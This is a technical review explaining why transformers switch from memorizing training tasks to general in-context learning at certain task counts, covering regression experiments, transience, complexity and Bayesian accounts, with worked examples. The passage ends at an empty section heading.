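# Why task-diversity thresholds fall where they do: Bayesian, complexity and competition accounts

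## The experiment that revealed the threshold

A task-diversity threshold is the number of distinct tasks in a training set at which a neural network switches from memorizing those tasks to applying a general method that also works on tasks outside the set. Researchers have measured such thresholds mostly in small networks trained on artificial data, where they can count the tasks exactly. Reported thresholds range from under a hundred tasks to tens of thousands, and researchers have proposed several competing explanations for where they fall. Much of this work goes back to an experiment that four researchers at Stanford University published in 2023.

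### Transformers and in-context learning

The networks are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer turns each item in a sequence, such as a word, into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes two steps in each layer. An attention operation compares each vector with the rest of the sequence and retrieves the relevant ones, and then a small feedforward network, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes what attention has retrieved. The final layer's output is a prediction of the next item.

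The network's predictions depend on its weights, the adjustable numbers inside these components. During training, an algorithm feeds the network many sequences, measures the error of its predictions (the loss) and changes the weights slightly each time to reduce the loss.

A trained transformer can often pick up a new rule from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "up" with "down" and "low" with "high" and then stops after "small". A capable language model continues with "big", having inferred from the two pairs that the rule is to name the opposite. In-context learning drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model whose developers had made no special effort to produce this ability.

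It was less clear how far the ability extends. Xie and colleagues had proposed in 2021 that a transformer learns a set of tasks during training and then infers which of them a prompt belongs to. On that view, it should fail on a task unlike any in the set. This is hard to test with language data because nobody knows how many tasks a large body of web text contains, or where one task ends and another begins. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, therefore studied the question in linear regression, where a task is a single vector.

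### The regression set-up

A task, here and in most of the later work, is one hidden rule that generates a training sequence. In regression the rule is a vector **w** with *d* components, and *d* is the task dimension. A sequence consists of *C* examples, where *C* is the context length. Each example pairs an input vector **x**, made of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, with a target

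*y* = **w** · **x** + noise.

The vector **w** stays the same throughout a sequence. The network reads the examples in order and predicts each target from the examples before it, so one pass produces *C* predictions. The number of earlier examples that give information about **w** rises from zero for the first prediction to *C* − 1 for the last. The loss is the squared error averaged over all *C* predictions. In most runs, Raventós and colleagues set *d* to 8, *C* to 16 and the noise variance to 0.25.

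Their central variable was the task count *T*, the number of distinct tasks in the training set. Before training, they drew *T* vectors from a standard normal distribution and kept them fixed. Each training sequence combined one of these vectors, picked at random, with fresh inputs and noise. The network therefore never trained on the same sequence twice, but it could memorize the list of vectors.

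The experiment used two sizes of network. The base model had 8 layers and represented each item with 128 numbers, and the small model had 4 layers and 64 numbers. Standard training of the base model ran for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in all. These were divided among the tasks, so each task appeared about two million times when there were 64 tasks, but only about 120 times when there were 2^20 (roughly a million, the most in the study).

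After training, each network was tested on seen tasks and on new ones. The seen tasks reused the frozen vectors with new inputs and noise. The new tasks used fresh vectors drawn from the full normal distribution, so a network could do well on them only with a method that works for regression in general.

Regression also lets an experimenter write down the best possible predictor for each test. The memorizing predictor assumes that the *T* training tasks are the only ones that exist, and averages them, weighting each by how well it fits the examples so far. The generalizing predictor assumes that **w** could be any vector from the normal distribution. In this setting it is ridge regression, a standard method for fitting noisy data that favours small coefficients. Both are Bayes-optimal, meaning that each has the lowest expected error given its prior, which is its assumption about which tasks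 can occur. An experimenter can tell which predictor a network resembles by comparing their outputs, without looking inside the network.

### What the networks did

With up to about 2^6 (64) training tasks, the base model's error on those tasks closely tracked that of the memorizing predictor, and it did far worse than ridge regression on new tasks. Above 64 tasks, the model gradually diverged from the memorizing predictor, doing better than it on new tasks and worse on training tasks. At high task counts, the model's error was close to that of ridge regression on both.

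Some convergence toward ridge regression was inevitable, because as *T* grows, the training vectors fill the space of possible tasks more densely and the memorizing predictor itself becomes more like ridge regression. But the network converged with far fewer tasks. At around 2^15 tasks, it nearly matched ridge regression on new tasks, while the memorizing predictor was still much worse.

Two further checks suggest that the network had changed its method. Raventós and colleagues first tested the networks on blends of two training vectors, which are hardest to predict midway between the two. At that midpoint, a network trained on 2^5 tasks did no better than the memorizing predictor. With 2^10 tasks the network beat that predictor but fell short of ridge regression, and with 2^15 it matched ridge regression. The second check tested whether the network was still memorizing, but imprecisely enough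 to cover some new tasks as well. The researchers built a memorizing predictor that blurred each training vector into a small cloud, and tuned the width of the clouds for the best results on new tasks. The network still outperformed it.

The network shifts gradually from one predictor to the other, so the error curves alone do not reveal a threshold. To find one, Raventós and colleagues gave the network more data about the same tasks, holding *T* fixed and raising the number of sequences per step from 256 to 512 and then to 1,024. Between 2^10 and 2^14 tasks, the extra data made networks less like ridge regression. One would expect this at every task count, because seeing each vector more often should push a network towards memorizing. But somewhere between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks the effect reversed, and beyond that point more data about the same finite set of tasks made the network *more* like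 ridge regression.

The threshold in the 2023 experiment is this crossing point, the task count above which more data per task moves the network towards generalizing instead of memorizing. It lies between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for the base model and between 2,048 and 4,096 for the small model. The researchers give the small model's threshold as about 2^11.5, or some 2,900 tasks.

The crossing fell in the same place when they doubled the number of training steps instead of the number of sequences per step. They also trained networks with 128, 256 and 512 sequences per step, adjusting the number of steps to keep the total constant, and these networks behaved identically. The behavior seems to depend on how many sequences the network sees for each task. They inferred from the opposite movements on the two sides of the crossing that the gradual drift would become an abrupt switch with unlimited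 data per task. This is an extrapolation from a few doublings of the data, and later work disputes their related claim that longer training does not move the threshold.

The threshold also depends on the task dimension. In a larger, 12-layer network, with the context length and noise scaled to match, it was roughly 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16 tasks for *d* = 8, 16 and 32, doubling each time the dimension doubled. The number of vectors needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension, so the network cannot be switching at the point where its training tasks cover that space.

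Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold, though the networks with heavier penalties also performed worse. Adding layers to the small model or widening its vectors raised its threshold. Widening the base model did not change its threshold, and Raventós and colleagues suggest that the small model, unlike the base model, was short of capacity.

### Why settle for a higher loss?

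These results are odd because training only minimizes loss on the training tasks, where the memorizing predictor has, by construction, the lowest expected loss. Ridge regression does not use the fact that **w** is one of *T* known vectors. With 64 candidates, the memorizing predictor can usually identify **w** from a few examples, whereas ridge regression has to estimate its eight components from noisy data. The difference in loss shrinks as *T* grows, but it had not disappeared at the threshold. Above the threshold, networks moved closer to ridge regression as their data increased, even though solutions with lower training loss existed.

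Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ask in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* why a network learns a solution that underfits its training data. One possible answer is that it lacks the capacity to store every task. They then ask why, in that case, it learns the one underfitting solution that matches the process that actually generated the tasks, when so many others are available. They also ask why some networks find this general solution first and abandon it later.

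That last behaviour is transience, in which a network first generalizes and then, with more training, switches to memorizing. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, named it and first demonstrated it systematically, in a different setting from regression. They trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters from 1,600 classes. Each sequence contained eight labelled images followed by one unlabelled image, and three of the eight came from the same class as the unlabelled one. Since each class kept its label throughout training, the network could find the right label either by copying it from the matching images in the context or by recalling it from its weights.

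To separate the two, Singh and colleagues used test sequences in which the classes carried arbitrary new labels, so a model could succeed only by copying. Accuracy on this test rose early in training and later declined, but the training loss kept falling and so did not reveal the decline. Chan and colleagues had used the same settings in 2022 but stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

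Several groups contributed to the observation that in-context learning can fade during training. Chan and colleagues had already seen it fade when the training data favoured it only weakly. Singh and colleagues showed that it fades even when copying from the context is enough to solve every training sequence. Panwar and colleagues independently reported the same pattern in regression, which they called "forgetting". At task counts from 2^7 to 2^11, their networks matched ridge regression partway through training and then moved away from it. The learning curves of Raventós and colleagues have the same shape below the threshold. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) calls the regression version "transient ridge".

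Transience makes the puzzle harder. A network that ends up memorizing evidently had the capacity to do so, so a shortage of capacity cannot explain why it generalized first. In the image experiments, a penalty on large weights kept in-context learning from fading, at least for as long as the runs lasted. Singh and colleagues conclude that the general solution needs smaller weights than the memorized one. Weight decay also lowered the thresholds in regression, which is consistent with this conclusion.

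### Different measurements under one name

Later papers report task-diversity thresholds, but many of them measure something else, and their numbers differ from those of the 2023 experiment. The clearest case is the replication by Panwar and colleagues, who used the same task dimension, noise variance and network size as the base model. They classified each network by its behaviour at the end of training. Networks trained on up to 2^6 tasks agreed with the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 2^12 or more agreed with ridge regression. Between 2^7 and 2^11 tasks, they agreed with neither. By this standard, generalization begins at 4,096 tasks. By the crossing-point standard, a network trained on 4,096 tasks is still well below the threshold, because additional data would move it back towards memorizing. The two findings are compatible because the replication measures the network's behaviour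 when training stops, while the crossing point depends on how that behaviour changes with more data.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, also look at final behaviour, but in a classification problem where the task count is the number of item-label pairs in the training set. They plot accuracy on new items against the number of pairs and fit an S-shaped curve to locate the threshold. A threshold of this kind describes the odds across many runs, because individual networks near it mostly either memorize or learn in context. When they trained about 250 networks at 9,666 pairs, differing only in their random starting point, some acquired in-context learning fairly early and the rest never did, with few cases in between.

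A third approach is to look inside the network for a circuit, a part that carries out one identifiable computation. Gibson and colleagues trained transformers on Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their first threshold is the task count above which training at some point produces an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. Their second is the task count above which the network never switches to memorizing, however long it trains. They estimated this second threshold by extrapolating from how long the switch took at lower task counts.

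Wurgaft and colleagues place the boundary where the posterior odds of the two predictors are even, meaning that both are equally probable given the data. In a trained network, they identify this point with a relative distance of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means that the outputs match the generalizing predictor and 1 that they match the memorizing one. Relative distance changes during training, so the threshold number of tasks depends on how long the network has been trained.

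| Work | Training data | What marks the threshold | Task count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raventós and colleagues | Regression, *d* = 8 | More data per task stops favouring memorizing | 2^14 to 2^15 (base model); about 2^11.5 (small model) |
| Panwar and colleagues | Regression, *d* = 8 | Final behaviour agrees with ridge regression | 2^12 |
| Nguyen and Reddy | Labelled items | Curve fitted to final accuracy on new items | About 10,000 |
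| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains, 10 states | An induction head appears during training | About 94 |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains, 10 states | Memorizing never wins, however long the training | About 7,000 (extrapolated) |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Urns, regression, classification | Even posterior odds, or relative distance of 0.5 | Depends on training length |

The two figures for Markov chains differ by a factor of about 75, even though they come from the same architecture and the same kind of data. A theory that correctly predicts one may not apply to the other.

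*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) measures diversity as the share of the task space that the training tasks cover, rather than the number of tasks. The training vectors come from a cap on the surface of a sphere, and the networks begin to solve tasks on the opposite side once the cap extends about 120 degrees from its centre. That angle stayed the same at every task dimension tested, whereas the threshold number of tasks that Raventós and colleagues measured doubled each time *d* doubled.

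## What memorizing gains in fit and what it costs to describe

One group of theories explains these thresholds as a tradeoff between how well the memorizing predictor fits and how long its description is. Its fit advantage is how far its loss on the training tasks falls below the generalizing predictor's. Its complexity penalty comes from having to store every task. The formulas for the two predictors show that adding tasks shrinks the advantage and raises the penalty. Beyond some number of tasks, the penalty therefore outweighs the advantage.

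### The two predictors in formulas

In regression, both predictors estimate the hidden vector from the examples so far and take the dot product of that estimate with the next input. The memorizing predictor's estimate is a weighted average of the stored vectors **w**₁ to **w**_T:

**ŵ** = Σᵢ πᵢ **w**ᵢ, with πᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²).

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error that **w**ᵢ makes on the examples so far, σ² is the noise variance, and the weights πᵢ sum to one. Before the first example, every weight is 1/*T*. At the noise variance of 0.25 that Raventós and colleagues used, a vector whose total squared error is 1 higher than another's gets about a seventh of the other's weight.

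The generalizing predictor is ridge regression:

**ŵ** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀ**y**.

The rows of X are the inputs so far, **y** lists their targets, and I is the identity matrix. Without the term σ²I, this would be ordinary least squares. The term pulls the estimate towards zero, the average of all possible task vectors, but has less effect as examples accumulate. The formula contains no stored vectors, so ridge regression is the same predictor regardless of the number of tasks.

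Wurgaft and colleagues also study a simpler problem, in which each task is an urn holding balls of *m* types in fixed proportions. A sequence is a series of draws with replacement, and the network predicts the type of the next ball. The memorizing predictor again averages over what it has stored. If *w*ᵢ(*k*) is the share of type *k* in urn *i*, and *n*ⱼ counts the balls of type *j* drawn so far, then

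*p*(*k*) = Σᵢ πᵢ *w*ᵢ(*k*), with πᵢ proportional to the product over all types *j* of *w*ᵢ(*j*) raised to the power *n*ⱼ.

The generalizing predictor treats all possible proportions as equally likely beforehand. It adds one to each count and divides by the number of draws so far, *N*, plus the number of ball types:

*p*(*k*) = (*n*ₖ + 1) / (*N* + *m*).

With eight types and four red balls in ten draws, the probability that the next ball is red is 5/18, or about 0.28. Wurgaft and colleagues print only the sequence length as the denominator, which would make the eight probabilities add up to 1.8.

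### Why the fit advantage shrinks

The cleanest way to compare the predictors is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened. Log losses on successive items add up to the log loss on the whole sequence. The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The benchmark is the log loss of a predictor given the task that generated the sequence.

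The memorizing predictor gives a sequence the average of its probabilities under the *T* stored tasks. One of those tasks is the true one, and the other terms cannot be negative, so the average is at least 1/*T* times the probability under the true task. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's loss on the whole sequence exceeds the benchmark by at most log *T*. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses the general form of this inequality, in which the loss of a predictor that mixes many tasks exceeds the benchmark by at most log(1/*w*) on a task with prior weight *w*. The bound does not depend on the length of the sequence, because the predictor has nothing more to learn once it has identified the task.

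The generalizing predictor has *d* parameters to estimate. *C* examples determine each parameter to within a margin proportional to 1/√*C*, so the number of distinguishable values is proportional to √*C*. Identifying one of √*C* values adds log √*C*, or ½ log *C*, to the loss. For *d* parameters the excess loss is therefore about (*d*/2) log *C*, plus a constant that depends on the noise and the prior, and it keeps growing with the length of the sequence.

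The difference between the two excesses is memorizing's fit advantage per sequence, which is at least about (*d*/2) log *C* − log *T*. The advantage grows with sequence length and the number of parameters, and shrinks as the number of tasks increases.

A coin is an urn with two types of ball, and its only parameter is its bias. Suppose that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Someone who knows the coin then has an average loss of exactly half a nat per flip. The generalizing predictor starts by giving heads a probability of one half, which costs ln 2 = 0.69 nats on the first flip, an excess of 0.19. Its total excess over *C* flips, averaged over all biases, is

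ln(*C* + 1) + (the average of ln(*C* choose *h*) over *h* = 0, 1, …, *C*) − *C*/2.

This comes to 2.40 + 3.46 − 5, or about 0.85 nats, for 10 flips and about 1.90 nats for 100. If the training set contains only two coins, the memorizing predictor's excess is at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats for any sequence length. It therefore saves an average of at least 0.16 nats over 10 flips and 1.21 nats over 100.

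With three coins the bound is already ln 3 = 1.10 nats, more than the generalizing predictor loses over 10 flips, so the subtraction no longer guarantees any saving. The memorizing predictor's advantage still does not become negative, because that predictor is optimal on the training coins. The advantage equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the average of the *T* stored tasks and the average of all possible tasks. The stored tasks are random draws, so their average approaches the average of all possible tasks as *T* grows, and for large *T* the divergence falls in proportion to 1/*T*. For 10 flips, the expected advantage is at most about 2/*T* nats, which is 0.02 nats with 100 coins.

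The same accounting applies to the 2023 regression experiment. In its standard set-up, the examples provide on average about 22 bits of information about the hidden vector, which equals the generalizing predictor's total excess log loss. Identifying one of 2^15 tasks, the upper end of the base model's threshold, adds at most 15 bits to the memorizing predictor's log loss, so memorizing would still save at least 7 bits per sequence there. The shrinking fit advantage therefore cannot explain the threshold by itself, and some other factor must count against memorizing.

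A low average loss can also hide a large loss on a single task. Li and Teng prove that a predictor whose average loss is within η of the ideal mixture's can still do worse than the mixture by on the order of η/*w* on a task of prior weight *w*. With 1,024 equally likely tasks, an average shortfall of 0.02 bits allows a shortfall of about 20 bits on one of them. A network could thus nearly match the memorizing predictor's average loss without having stored every task.

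### The length of a description

Theorists measure the complexity of a function *f* by its Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*f*), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language changes *K*(*f*) by at most an additive constant, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) explain this invariance in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. They also explain the measure's main drawback, which is that no algorithm can compute *K* exactly, because none can decide in general whether a candidate program will ever halt.

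The coding theorem links complexity to probability. If someone writes a program by flipping a coin for each bit, the chance that it computes *f* is roughly 2^(−*K*(*f*)). This suggests using 2^(−*K*) as a prior over hypotheses, so that each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest program halves its prior probability. Li and Teng note that this works as a prior because no valid program is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality the terms 2^(−*K*) add up to no more than one.

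The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, applies the same idea to data. Suppose a sender wants to transmit a data set in as few bits as possible. In a two-part code, the sender first describes a model and then encodes the data with the model's help:

total length = *K*(model) − log₂ *p*(data | model).

The second term is the model's log loss on the data, in bits. The model with the shortest total, which gives the best compression, is also the most probable one given the data under the prior 2^(−*K*).

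A program for the memorizing predictor needs a short routine to compute the weights and a table of all *T* tasks. The tasks are independent random draws, so the table has no pattern that would allow a shorter description. With *d* numbers per task and *b* bits per number, it takes up *T* × *d* × *b* bits. A program for ridge regression, or for counting balls and adding one, needs no table, and its length doesn't depend on the number of tasks. The memorizing program is therefore longer by about *Tdb* bits, give or take a constant for the difference between the routines.

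### A break-even example

Memorizing improves the fit to every training sequence, while the table has to be described only once. Memorizing gives the shorter total description when the number of sequences times the fit advantage per sequence exceeds the size of the table. The figures below are invented to illustrate the rule.

A table of 1,024 tasks, with 8 numbers per task and 10 bits per number, takes up 81,920 bits. If memorizing saves 0.02 bits per sequence, the total savings equal the table's size after 81,920 / 0.02 sequences, or about 4.1 million. With 4,096 tasks, the table is four times as large. If the saving per sequence also falls to a quarter, it takes 16 times as many sequences, or about 66 million, to match the table's size.

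| Tasks | Table | Fit advantage per sequence | Break-even | Sequences per task at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 81,920 bits | 0.02 bits | About 4.1 million sequences | 4,000 |
| 4,096 | 327,680 bits | 0.005 bits | About 65.5 million sequences | 16,000 |

When the advantage of memorizing falls in proportion to 1/*T*, as it eventually does for coins, the training length at which memorizing breaks even grows with the square of the task count, so four times as many tasks require 16 times as much training. A learner with a fixed amount of training should therefore stop memorizing at a task count proportional to the square root of that amount. For example, a learner that stops training after 10 million sequences would memorize the set of 1,024 tasks but generalize from the set of 4,096.

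The rule describes an ideal compressor, which extracts everything it can from each sequence. It also implies that if the fit advantage stays above zero and training never ends, the total gain in fit from any finite table eventually exceeds the table's description length. Applying the rule to a trained network requires assuming that gradient descent, the algorithm that trains the network, penalizes complexity in roughly the same way.

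### Does next-token training already charge for complexity?

Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) argue in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that training a network to predict the next item amounts to minimizing error and complexity together, even though the training loss has no explicit term for the length of a program.

Their argument relies on prequential coding, a way to transmit data without transmitting a model. The sender and receiver agree on a learning algorithm in advance. The sender encodes the first item with an untrained model, and both sides then train on that item. The sender encodes each later item with the model trained on all the earlier ones, and both sides train again. The length of the code is the sum of the log losses on the items, each measured before training on that item. A complicated model takes many items to learn, and the losses are large in the meantime,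 so its complexity adds to the total without anyone having to measure it.

A transformer goes through the same steps inside a single sequence. At each position it infers a model from the items so far and incurs a loss on the next one. The sum of these losses is exactly the prequential code length, with the transformer as the learning algorithm. In the coin example, the generalizing predictor loses 0.85 nats over ten flips because it has to learn the bias from the context.

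To test the idea, Elmoznino and colleagues trained transformers with the same architecture either to predict unseen items, as usual, or to predict the label of an item already in the context, which rewards only fit to past data. The tasks included linear regression in three dimensions, fitting sums of sine waves, and a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. Networks trained to predict unseen items made better predictions from short contexts, and the gap was wider on the harder tasks. With long contexts the two objectives gave equal results, as the theory predicts, because fit then dominates the total. In noisy curve fitting with 15 examples, the networks trained on past items produced needlessly wiggly curves of high polynomial order.

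Elmoznino and colleagues report limits to this result. On Mastermind, an ordinary network trained from scratch on each data set overtook the in-context learners once it had enough data. GPT-4, prompted with the rules and some examples, did worse on the same game than a baseline that tracked only how often each answer occurred. A suitable objective does not guarantee that a particular network will reach low values of it on a new task.

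The main difficulty in applying this argument to the threshold is that it covers only the complexity of the model that a network infers from one context, such as an estimate of **w**. A complete code must also include the complexity of the network itself, which the next-token loss omits. The table of stored tasks belongs to this omitted term. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that training on many data sets keeps a learner from memorizing a single one, but a learner with enough capacity can still store all *T* of them. The prequential code length on the training tasks is the next-token loss, so minimizing that loss still favours memorizing, and anything that discourages storing the table has to come from the network's architecture or training.

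### Evidence that networks favour simple functions

There is a good deal of evidence for such a pressure. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tested the break-even rule most directly in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image offered three clues: the digit's shape, its colour, and a watermark from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks could raise accuracy on the training distribution only if the network had memorized the bank, much as the memorizing predictor has to store its tasks.

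For each clue, Marty and colleagues estimated the fixed cost of a model that relies on it and the saving per example, and calculated the size of the training set at which a different clue would give the shortest total description. They then trained networks on data sets of many sizes and recorded where the networks actually switched. Across all configurations the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. With the watermarks in play, networks relied most on the shape of the digit at intermediate data sizes and abandoned it for the watermarks when data was plentiful. On the theory, a larger bank costs more to describe and should delay that switch. (One figure caption in the paper has the switch coming earlier, which contradicts the text and the formula.)

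This strongly supports a trade-off between a fixed complexity penalty and a better fit to each example, but it gives weaker support for using program length to measure that complexity. Marty and colleagues measured each model's complexity by prequential coding. They trained networks on growing amounts of data and added up the excess loss before the networks converged. This measure treats a model as simple if a network learns it from few examples, so the prediction already includes the network's inductive biases.

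Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, looked for the preference in untrained networks. There are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, functions that map seven binary inputs to one binary output. The researchers set the weights of a fully connected network at random 100 million times and recorded which of these functions it computed each time. Simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, in line with the coding theorem. Because *K* cannot be computed, they measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, a type of method used in common file compression.

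Mingard and colleagues also weakened the preference for simple functions. In networks with tanh activations, a wider spread of initial weights makes complex functions more likely. They trained such networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks with the weaker preference made many more errors when the target function was simple, while all the networks did badly on very complex targets. The number of functions of complexity *K* grows as 2^*K*, so a preference that falls off as 2^(−*K*) is just strong enough to keep the complex functions from outweighing the simple ones. The weakened networks still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times more likely than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex functions.

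It is less clear how much of the preference comes from the architecture and how much from gradient descent. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared image classifiers trained by gradient descent with typical networks among all those that fit the training set perfectly. They sampled the second group with a method from statistical physics, using networks whose weights can take only two values. The trained networks generalized better, but their lead usually shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. It seems that gradient descent matters most when data is scarce, and that architecture accounts for more of the result as data increases. The training sets were tiny compared with those in the threshold experiments, so the trend may not hold there.

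Transformers appear to favour simple functions more strongly than some other networks do. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) measure the simplicity of a function on bit strings by its sensitivity, the average number of single bits that would change the output if flipped. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of sequence network, on inputs with some bits flipped at random. When the target was a majority vote among a few of the bits, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. With random target functions, however, the transformers reached nearly optimal accuracy on noisy inputs but failed on clean ones. The best rule for noisy data is usually simpler than the true rule, and the transformers learned the simpler one.

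In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) found a similar contrast with multi-layer perceptrons used as complete networks. The task was to work out which half of a string's bits determine whether the label is odd or even. Transformers coped better with noisy labels but struggled with long strings even with plenty of data, whereas the perceptrons kept improving. The comparison is confounded because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different regularization settings. Paren also found that training accuracy stayed low in the hard cases, so part of the apparent bias toward simplicity is slow learning.

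Further evidence comes from weight decay, which lowered the threshold in regression. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) proves a link between the size of a network's weights and program length. The theorem applies to transformers that run the same block of layers repeatedly and store each weight at a fixed precision. For these networks, the smallest total weight size needed to compute a function *f* approaches *K*(*f*) / log₂ *K*(*f*) as *K*(*f*) grows, measured in units of the weight precision. By this result, a larger table of tasks requires a larger total weight size, so weight decay penalizes the table. The theorem covers only the smallest possible weights, and the networks in the threshold experiments do not repeat a block of layers. Musat's preliminary analysis also suggests that the link does not hold for the whole range of weights that a standard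 random prior would allow.

### What is simple for a transformer?

None of these experiments tests whether a table of regression vectors or ridge regression is simpler for a transformer. They show a bias toward functions that are simple by some measure, and the measures differ. Paren lists several that researchers have used, including the number of straight pieces in a decision boundary, low frequency, and the number of parameters a network needs to learn the function. These measures often agree in practice, but Paren sees no consensus on what "simple" means.

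*K* has a special status in theory because it is optimal, up to a constant, among all computable ways of measuring description length. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) objects that this status does not extend to any real predictor, because a real predictor must correspond to some computable measure and *K* is not computable. Mingard and colleagues' Lempel–Ziv measure is one such computable measure, although they report similar results with others.

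The objection matters for the two predictors here. In Python, ridge regression takes a line or two, because a library routine solves the system of equations. A transformer has no such routine and has to build the calculation from attention and MLP layers. Comparing a context with a list of stored vectors may or may not be easier for it. Wurgaft and colleagues, who estimate complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data files, acknowledge that some operations may be easier for a transformer to implement than others. They assume a simple relation between program length and how complex a predictor is for a transformer to implement, and they call this assumption a crucial limitation of their analysis.

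Part of the complexity account survives this objection. If the mismatch only adds a fixed number of bits to one predictor or the other, it matters less as the table grows. A thousand bits either way would barely shift the break-even point for a table of 81,920 bits. The invariance theorem guarantees such a fixed difference only between universal computers, and a transformer with a set number of layers is not one. The number of bits it needs per stored number could differ from the ten in the example by some factor, and the break-even training length would shift by the same factor. Program length can thus support the prediction that memorizing takes more bits as tasks are added, but it cannot be used to predict the task count at which a given network should switch.

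Training may also fail to find a solution that has a short description. Shaw and colleagues built a transformer by hand that solved an algorithmic task with very compressible weights. They also devised a training objective that penalizes description length, and the hand-built solution scored better on it than the alternatives. Standard optimizers starting from random weights still failed to find such a solution. A theory of the threshold therefore needs either a measure of complexity that reflects how a transformer represents a solution, such as the local learning coefficient of singular learning theory, or an account of how fast training reaches each solution.

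## The hierarchical Bayesian model

Wurgaft and colleagues measure complexity by program length despite these drawbacks, and use a few fitted parameters to compensate for them. Their model predicts a transformer's outputs through most of training without using its weights. Its only inputs are the fit and complexity of the two predictors and the length of training.

The approach borrows from rational analysis, a method that the psychologist John R. Anderson introduced in cognitive science. Rational analysis explains behaviour as the best possible response to an environment, given the learner's goals and limitations. Here the learner is a network, and Wurgaft and colleagues attribute two limitations to it: it learns less from each sequence than an ideal learner would, and it favours simple solutions.

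### A weighted average of two predictors

The model treats the network's output as a mixture. If M is the memorizing predictor's prediction for the next item and G is the generalizing predictor's, then

network's prediction = *p* · M + (1 − *p*) · G.

The weight *p* is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor given the training data. Each predictor is also Bayesian, because it infers a task from the context. Wurgaft and colleagues call the model hierarchical because it has these two levels of inference. Earlier Bayesian accounts, such as the one Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021, described in-context learning with a single predictor.

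The weight depends only on the task count and the length of training, so it is the same for every sequence. An ideal Bayesian learner would also adjust it within a sequence, since a run of balls that none of the stored urns is likely to produce is evidence against the memorizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model only to sequences from the training tasks and left new tasks to future work.

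### From training data to posterior odds

The posterior odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). By Bayes' rule, they equal the prior odds multiplied by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the training data under the memorizing predictor divided by its probability under the generalizing one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

η = log(Bayes factor) + log(prior odds).

When the log posterior odds η are zero, the two predictors have equal weight. At η = 3, the memorizing predictor has about 95% of the weight, and at η = −3 it has about 5%.

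Let Δ*L*(*T*) be the fit advantage per sequence. For an ideal learner, *n* training sequences add *n* · Δ*L*(*T*) to the log Bayes factor on average.

A network makes poorer use of its data, so Wurgaft and colleagues replace *n* with a smaller effective number. Their first assumption is that the loss falls as a power law during training:

*L*(*n*) ≈ *L*(∞) + *A* / *n*^α.

They add up the excess losses *A* / *n*^α over all the training steps and divide by *L*_Q, the loss of a predictor Q, which stands for what an ideal learner would gain from one step. For α below 1, the sum is close to *A* · *n*^(1−α) / (1 − α). The effective number is therefore

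*n*_eff = γ · *n*^(1−α), with γ = *A* / ((1 − α) · *L*_Q).

If α is 0.5, a hundred times as much training provides only ten times as much evidence.

The second assumption concerns the prior. The prior probability of a predictor is the total probability of all the weight settings that compute it, which nobody can calculate for a transformer. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that it is proportional to 2^(−*K*^β), where *K* is the predictor's program length and β is a fitted exponent. Setting β to 1 gives the prior from the coding theorem, and a smaller β weakens the preference for simplicity. The complexity cost of memorizing is then

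cost(*T*) = ln 2 · (*K*_M(*T*)^β − *K*_G^β),

where *K*_M(*T*) is the program length of the memorizing predictor, including its table of tasks, and *K*_G is that of the generalizing predictor. Putting the two parts together gives

η = γ · *n*^(1−α) · Δ*L*(*T*) − cost(*T*).

The evidence for memorizing grows with training, but the complexity penalty does not. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the evidence, so the network generalizes. Later, the evidence outweighs the penalty and the network shifts to memorizing, which is called transience.

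### Does the derivation hold up?

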